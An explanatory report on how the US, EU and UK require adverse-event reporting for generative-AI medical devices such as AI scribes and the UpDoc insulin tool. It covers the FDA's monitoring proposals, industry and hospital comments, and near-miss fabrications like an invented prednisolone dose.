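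McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that two weeks after the briefing, the Californian company UpDoc announced FDA clearance of what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing language models. The FDA had cleared the software six months earlier, on 23 December 2025, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for changing the dose, and patients report their blood sugar by voice or text. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The model therefore can't set the dose, but it could still get a blood sugar reading wrong or describe an instruction badly.

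FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model. It cites usability studies and software testing, and lists clinical studies as not applicable. It requires any planned update to keep the fixed dosing logic. An undated MedTech Dive article, published after the August paper, still said that no regulated device on the market used generative AI. A journalist could understandably reach that conclusion from the FDA's public documents.

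The FDA classified UpDoc as "Calculator, Drug Dose", so a report that its conversational software had misled a patient would be grouped with reports about ordinary dose calculators. An analyst looking for every report about a language model would have to know UpDoc's name to find that one.

### Who must report what to the FDA?

Medical devices of every risk class are subject to adverse event reporting. Federal regulations set different reporting duties for the companies that make or import devices and for the facilities that use them. Reporting deadlines run from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

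| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to; malfunctions likely to do so if they happened again | The FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger to the public requires urgent action |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | The FDA and the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the kind described above | The manufacturer | 30 days |
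| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or the FDA if nobody knows who made the device | 10 working days |

Doctors' offices, individual clinicians and patients have no duty to report under these rules, though they may do so voluntarily. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. The duty to report near misses therefore falls almost entirely on the manufacturer, which may never hear about them.

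The FDA defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A hospital stay alone doesn't meet the definition, so some events in NCC MERP's category F, which covers temporary harm that led to a hospital admission, might not qualify.

Under the regulations, a device can contribute to an injury through poor design, poor labelling or user error, so a manufacturer can't leave a death unreported simply because a doctor signed the faulty note.

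### Would anyone have to report the prednisolone note?

Suppose the scribe that wrote "prednisolone 50 mg daily" were a medical device. The pharmacist stopped the prescription, so no one was injured and the hospital would not have to report anything. If someone told the manufacturer about the error, its staff would have to decide two things.

The first is whether the scribe malfunctioned. The regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or to perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the labelling. If the maker advertised that its notes contain only what people said, the invented dose is clearly a malfunction. But a maker whose labelling warned of occasional errors could argue that the scribe performed as intended.

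The August paper could strengthen that argument. The FDA is considering whether to judge some devices against a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). A median clinician makes mistakes, so if the FDA cleared a scribe because it made no more errors than a typical doctor, the scribe's maker might treat any single fabrication as part of the expected performance.

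The manufacturer must also decide whether the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Under FDA guidance, the chance need only be more than remote. A few days on too much prednisolone rarely do lasting damage, but months can, and the next invented dose might be for insulin or warfarin. A cautious manufacturer would report the malfunction, but another could reasonably decide that the risk was remote because pharmacists catch such errors.

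The false embolism raises the same two questions, because it led to an unnecessary scan and a day's delay but probably no lasting harm. American rules therefore allow for a report of a fabrication that hurt nobody, but only if the tool is a device, somebody tells the maker, and the maker considers the error both a malfunction and dangerous. The vendor's files may contain thousands of doses that doctors corrected, but if nobody at the company reads those files, it is doubtful that the company is "aware" of the errors.

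### Proposals to look for errors without waiting for reports

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. It was especially interested in drift, a gradual change in a tool's inputs or results. Congress later ordered the agency to report, within 90 days after its 2026 budget passed, on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after their release.

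The August 2026 discussion paper goes further but is not binding. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the accompanying web page, stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy change and doesn't address whether the FDA already has the powers it would need. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists risks including limited knowledge of the models that other companies supply and hallucinations that users may mistake for genuine information. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, rather than the underlying model alone.

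The proposed risk framework has two axes. One is how independently the software acts, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, divides into four levels: giving information that doesn't direct anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports these examples from the paper:

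| | Milder consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Directs a person's action | Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA recognises that informing shades gradually into directing. Arnold & Porter notes that a chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. A scribe would sit at the least independent end of the scale because it only writes text, but its notes can also direct care: "Start prednisolone 50 mg daily" in a signed plan works as an instruction to everyone who reads it.

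The paper describes three main ways to monitor a device after its release. In periodic re-benchmarking, the maker repeats a fixed set of tests and compares the results with those from before release. In sampled clinician review, clinicians examine some of the device's real inputs and outputs. The maker could also watch for drift in the device's performance. All three could detect fabrications that harmed nobody, because none depends on an injury or on someone at work noticing the error.

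Re-benchmarking is best at catching the effects of an update. Asgari and colleagues caught the harmful change to GPT-4's instructions by running the same consultations again. But a fixed set of tests won't show the effects of conditions at a particular hospital, such as noisy rooms or letters filed in the wrong records.

Sampled review uses real cases, so it could include the prednisolone draft even though the pharmacist caught the error. It could measure common errors such as omissions well, but it would need a large sample to find rare and dangerous ones. If a scribe invents a dangerous detail in one of every 1,000 notes, a review of 200 notes has only an 18% chance of including at least one such note (1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.18). A review of 3,000 notes would have a 95% chance, and the reviewers would still have to spot the error.

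The FDA also wants to know how to handle changes to the underlying model, which the device maker may not control. Arnold & Porter reports that the options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA approval before the change takes effect. A maker could also agree on a plan with the FDA in advance for certain changes, as UpDoc did. Lenz points out that current quality rules require makers to retest a device after a design change, but a generative device may drift without a distinct change to trigger retesting.

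Companies that develop AI models could give the FDA confidential files that device makers could cite in their applications. According to Innolitics, the paper suggests that these files could include promises to give notice of updates, as well as details of whether audit logs are available. Both would help an investigator find out which version of a model produced a false sentence. The files would be voluntary, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use.

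In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before its release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, a choice that could affect how many errors patients encounter. Innolitics argues that it should, since a trial tests one version on one group of patients while monitoring continues as both change. That is true, but monitoring detects an error only after the device has made it in real care. Lenz doubts the FDA will agree, because in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make this trade even where its own guidance allows it. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legislation.

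A maker could monitor an error without reporting it. For example, it could find that its scribe invents a dose in one of every 2,000 notes, record this in its own files and publish nothing. The accounts by Covington, Arnold & Porter and Lenz describe no new categories for adverse event reports. The FDA's outside advisers had discussed monitoring at a November 2024 meeting. According to RAPS's *Generative AI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory professionals, the committee's chair, Amy Bhatt, wanted the group to start creating the infrastructure for monitoring.

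### What hospitals, companies and patients asked for

The 2025 request drew more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive, and the 2026 paper drew more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Most of the debate is about whether AI needs its own reporting rules and who should do the work.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) wants the FDA to change the reports. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the AHA argues that the reporting variables leave out AI-specific risks and that reporters can choose only malfunction, injury or death. In fact, reports also include device problem codes, but those codes can't distinguish an invented diagnosis from a faulty blood test either. 24x7, a trade magazine, adds that the AHA wants reports to capture problems such as algorithmic instability.

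New variables would help an analyst who already has a report, but they wouldn't help with AI scribes that aren't devices. The AHA isn't asking the FDA to cover those scribes. It suggested that the agency focus on tools that diagnose or treat disease rather than on decision support and administrative tools. AHA members would then have better codes for a misread scan, but no new federal route for reporting a dose that a scribe invented in a note.

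Device companies mostly think the existing rules are enough. AdvaMed, a trade group, says quality management rules already provide robust ways to validate a product's design and monitor it after sale, and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, points out that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints. The objection to a second set of paperwork is reasonable, particularly for small companies. But people can only complain about errors they notice, and most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed the errors.

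The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) distinguishes "locked" models, which stay the same until the maker changes them, from models that keep learning from new data. It argues that a locked model may carry less risk and might not need special monitoring. The distinction makes sense for drift but is less useful for fabrication, because a locked language model can invent findings from its first day in use.

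The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, takes a middle position. It would require follow-up studies of high-risk devices and apply lighter oversight to administrative software.

Provider groups want developers to take responsibility. In 2025 the AHA said that many hospitals, especially small rural ones, lack the staff to monitor AI, and that flaws are hard to find because the systems are opaque. The American College of Surgeons supported monitoring but wanted vendors to do it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) found that provider groups made much the same case in their comments on the 2026 paper, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

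The vendor has the model, the instructions and often the recordings, but it rarely knows what happened to the patient. If a pharmacist misses a wrong dose and the patient falls ill, the evidence of harm is at the hospital. Vendors could do nearly all the monitoring of outputs, but they would still need hospitals to tell them about patient outcomes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two-axis idea to guide risk controls and monitoring. The Chamber, a business federation, doesn't want a device's position on those axes to decide which approval route it must take. It asks for worked examples because two companies could place similar products differently, and it wants the framework to exclude tools that aren't legally devices. It also asks the FDA to count the harm from sending patients to hospital needlessly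 as well as the harm from failing to send them.

Existing thresholds miss some harms that patients describe. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that a device's mistakes can lead to "extra visits, extra tests" and confusion or distress, which rarely appear in the usual measures. The false embolism would have caused all of these without causing a reportable injury.

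### The European Union's two reporting laws

In the EU, two laws can apply to the same product. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents under a system called vigilance. Article 73 of the 2024 AI Act requires the same of companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems. The two laws define serious incidents in similar terms but treat near misses very differently.

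| | AI Act, Article 73 | Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a high-risk AI system | The manufacturer of a device |
| Health events | Death or serious harm to health that the system directly or indirectly led to | Death or serious deterioration in health that the incident led to, or might have led to |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Deadline after a death | 10 days | 10 days |
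| Shortest deadline | 2 days, for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days, for a serious threat to public health |

The device law's definition of a serious incident includes the words "might have led", so device vigilance also covers near misses. If an AI tool invents an insulin dose, that could be a serious incident even if a nurse stops the injection. The AI Act's definition requires that the harm has happened, but the link to the AI system can be indirect. In draft guidance published in September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of an AI system that analyses a scan wrongly and leads a doctor to make a harmful decision.

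The AI Act limits double reporting. If a high-risk AI system is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, its provider uses Article 73 only to report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of patients. The provider reports deaths and injuries through device vigilance, so medical errors fall under the law that also covers near misses.

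Device vigilance also has a gap, because an "incident" must involve a malfunction, a decline in performance, a use error related to the design, inadequate information from the manufacturer or an undesirable side effect. A manufacturer that warned users about occasional fabrications could say, as an American manufacturer could, that none of these had occurred. The prednisolone note might also not count as serious, since a short course at that dose seldom causes a serious deterioration in health.

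Article 88 of the device law also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that aren't serious, if it could affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. A steady rate wouldn't trigger a report, however high it was. An AI scribe that began inventing twice as many doses after an update might come under this rule, even if pharmacists stopped them all. The manufacturer would have to count invented doses before and after the update to detect the increase.

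Many clinical tools won't count as high-risk under the AI Act. A medical device qualifies only if an outside body must assess it before sale, which excludes most devices in the lowest-risk class. The Act also lists some uses, including the triage of emergency patients, that are high-risk whether or not the product is a medical device. An AI scribe sold only for documentation would probably fall outside both groups.

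The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so in practice the duty to report won't apply until those rules do. The delay doesn't affect device vigilance requirements, which already apply.

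When the high-risk rules apply, a hospital that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. This is a stronger duty than hospitals have under the device law, which requires governments only to encourage reports from health professionals and patients. But the new duty covers only incidents in which harm occurred.

The Commission proposed further changes to the device law in December 2025. Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the usual deadline for reporting a serious incident would be extended from 15 to 30 days. The longer deadline would give manufacturers more time to investigate, but some AI scribe vendors could have deleted the recording by the time the regulator learned of the event.

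General chatbots come under a different part of the Act. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. If a current chatbot's advice led to a poisoning in Europe like the bromide case, and its maker found out, this duty could apply even though the chatbot isn't a medical device. The definition of a serious incident is the same, so the maker wouldn't have to report dangerous advice that the user ignored.

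### Britain's device rules and its AI commission

New rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They require every manufacturer to have a plan for collecting and analysing safety information, report serious incidents to the MHRA and look for trends. As in the EU, a serious incident includes one that might have led to death or a serious deterioration. Manufacturers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but 10 days for deaths and unexpected serious deterioration and 2 days for serious threats to public health. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device law instead.

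British rules may cover more AI scribes than American rules. In April 2025 NHS England advised hospitals and GP practices that scribes which use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices, and told them to look for products with at least the lowest class of registration. The same product could therefore be regulated as a medical device in Britain but not in the United States. Its maker would then have to consider reporting the invented dose to the MHRA, but might have no equivalent duty to the FDA.

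The false diabetes diagnosis in London shows how much reporting would still depend on the manufacturer's judgment. Annie was registered as a low-risk device, so the British rules can apply to errors of this kind. The patient came to no serious harm, but the false record could have misled a doctor in an emergency. The manufacturer would report the error if it took this possibility seriously, but might not if it accepted the NHS's explanation of "human error". However, the rules also cover use errors that result from a product's design, which could arguably include a screen that let a distracted member of staff save the uncorrected version.

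British clinicians can report device problems to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, but they have no general legal duty to do so. The MHRA learns of a near miss entered in LFPSE only if the reporter identifies the software. Manufacturers must report what they know, but often only pharmacists, nurses and doctors know about the errors that were caught.

The MHRA set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist who studies medical AI, chairs it, and Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, is deputy chair. Its members include clinicians, technology companies and patient representatives. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the commission asked for evidence on whether the present rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI tools change after release, and how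 to divide responsibility between manufacturers, health care organisations and clinicians.

The commission can only advise, so the MHRA or ministers would have to make any change to the reporting duties. Requiring makers to report every fabrication would be unworkable, because Asgari and colleagues found about 0.4 hallucinations per note. A maker could more realistically give the MHRA a regular count of major fabrications per 10,000 notes for each version of its tool, including fabrications that users corrected. Hospitals would then report individual errors that reached a patient or came close to causing serious harm, and the MHRA could compare these reports with the makers' counts.
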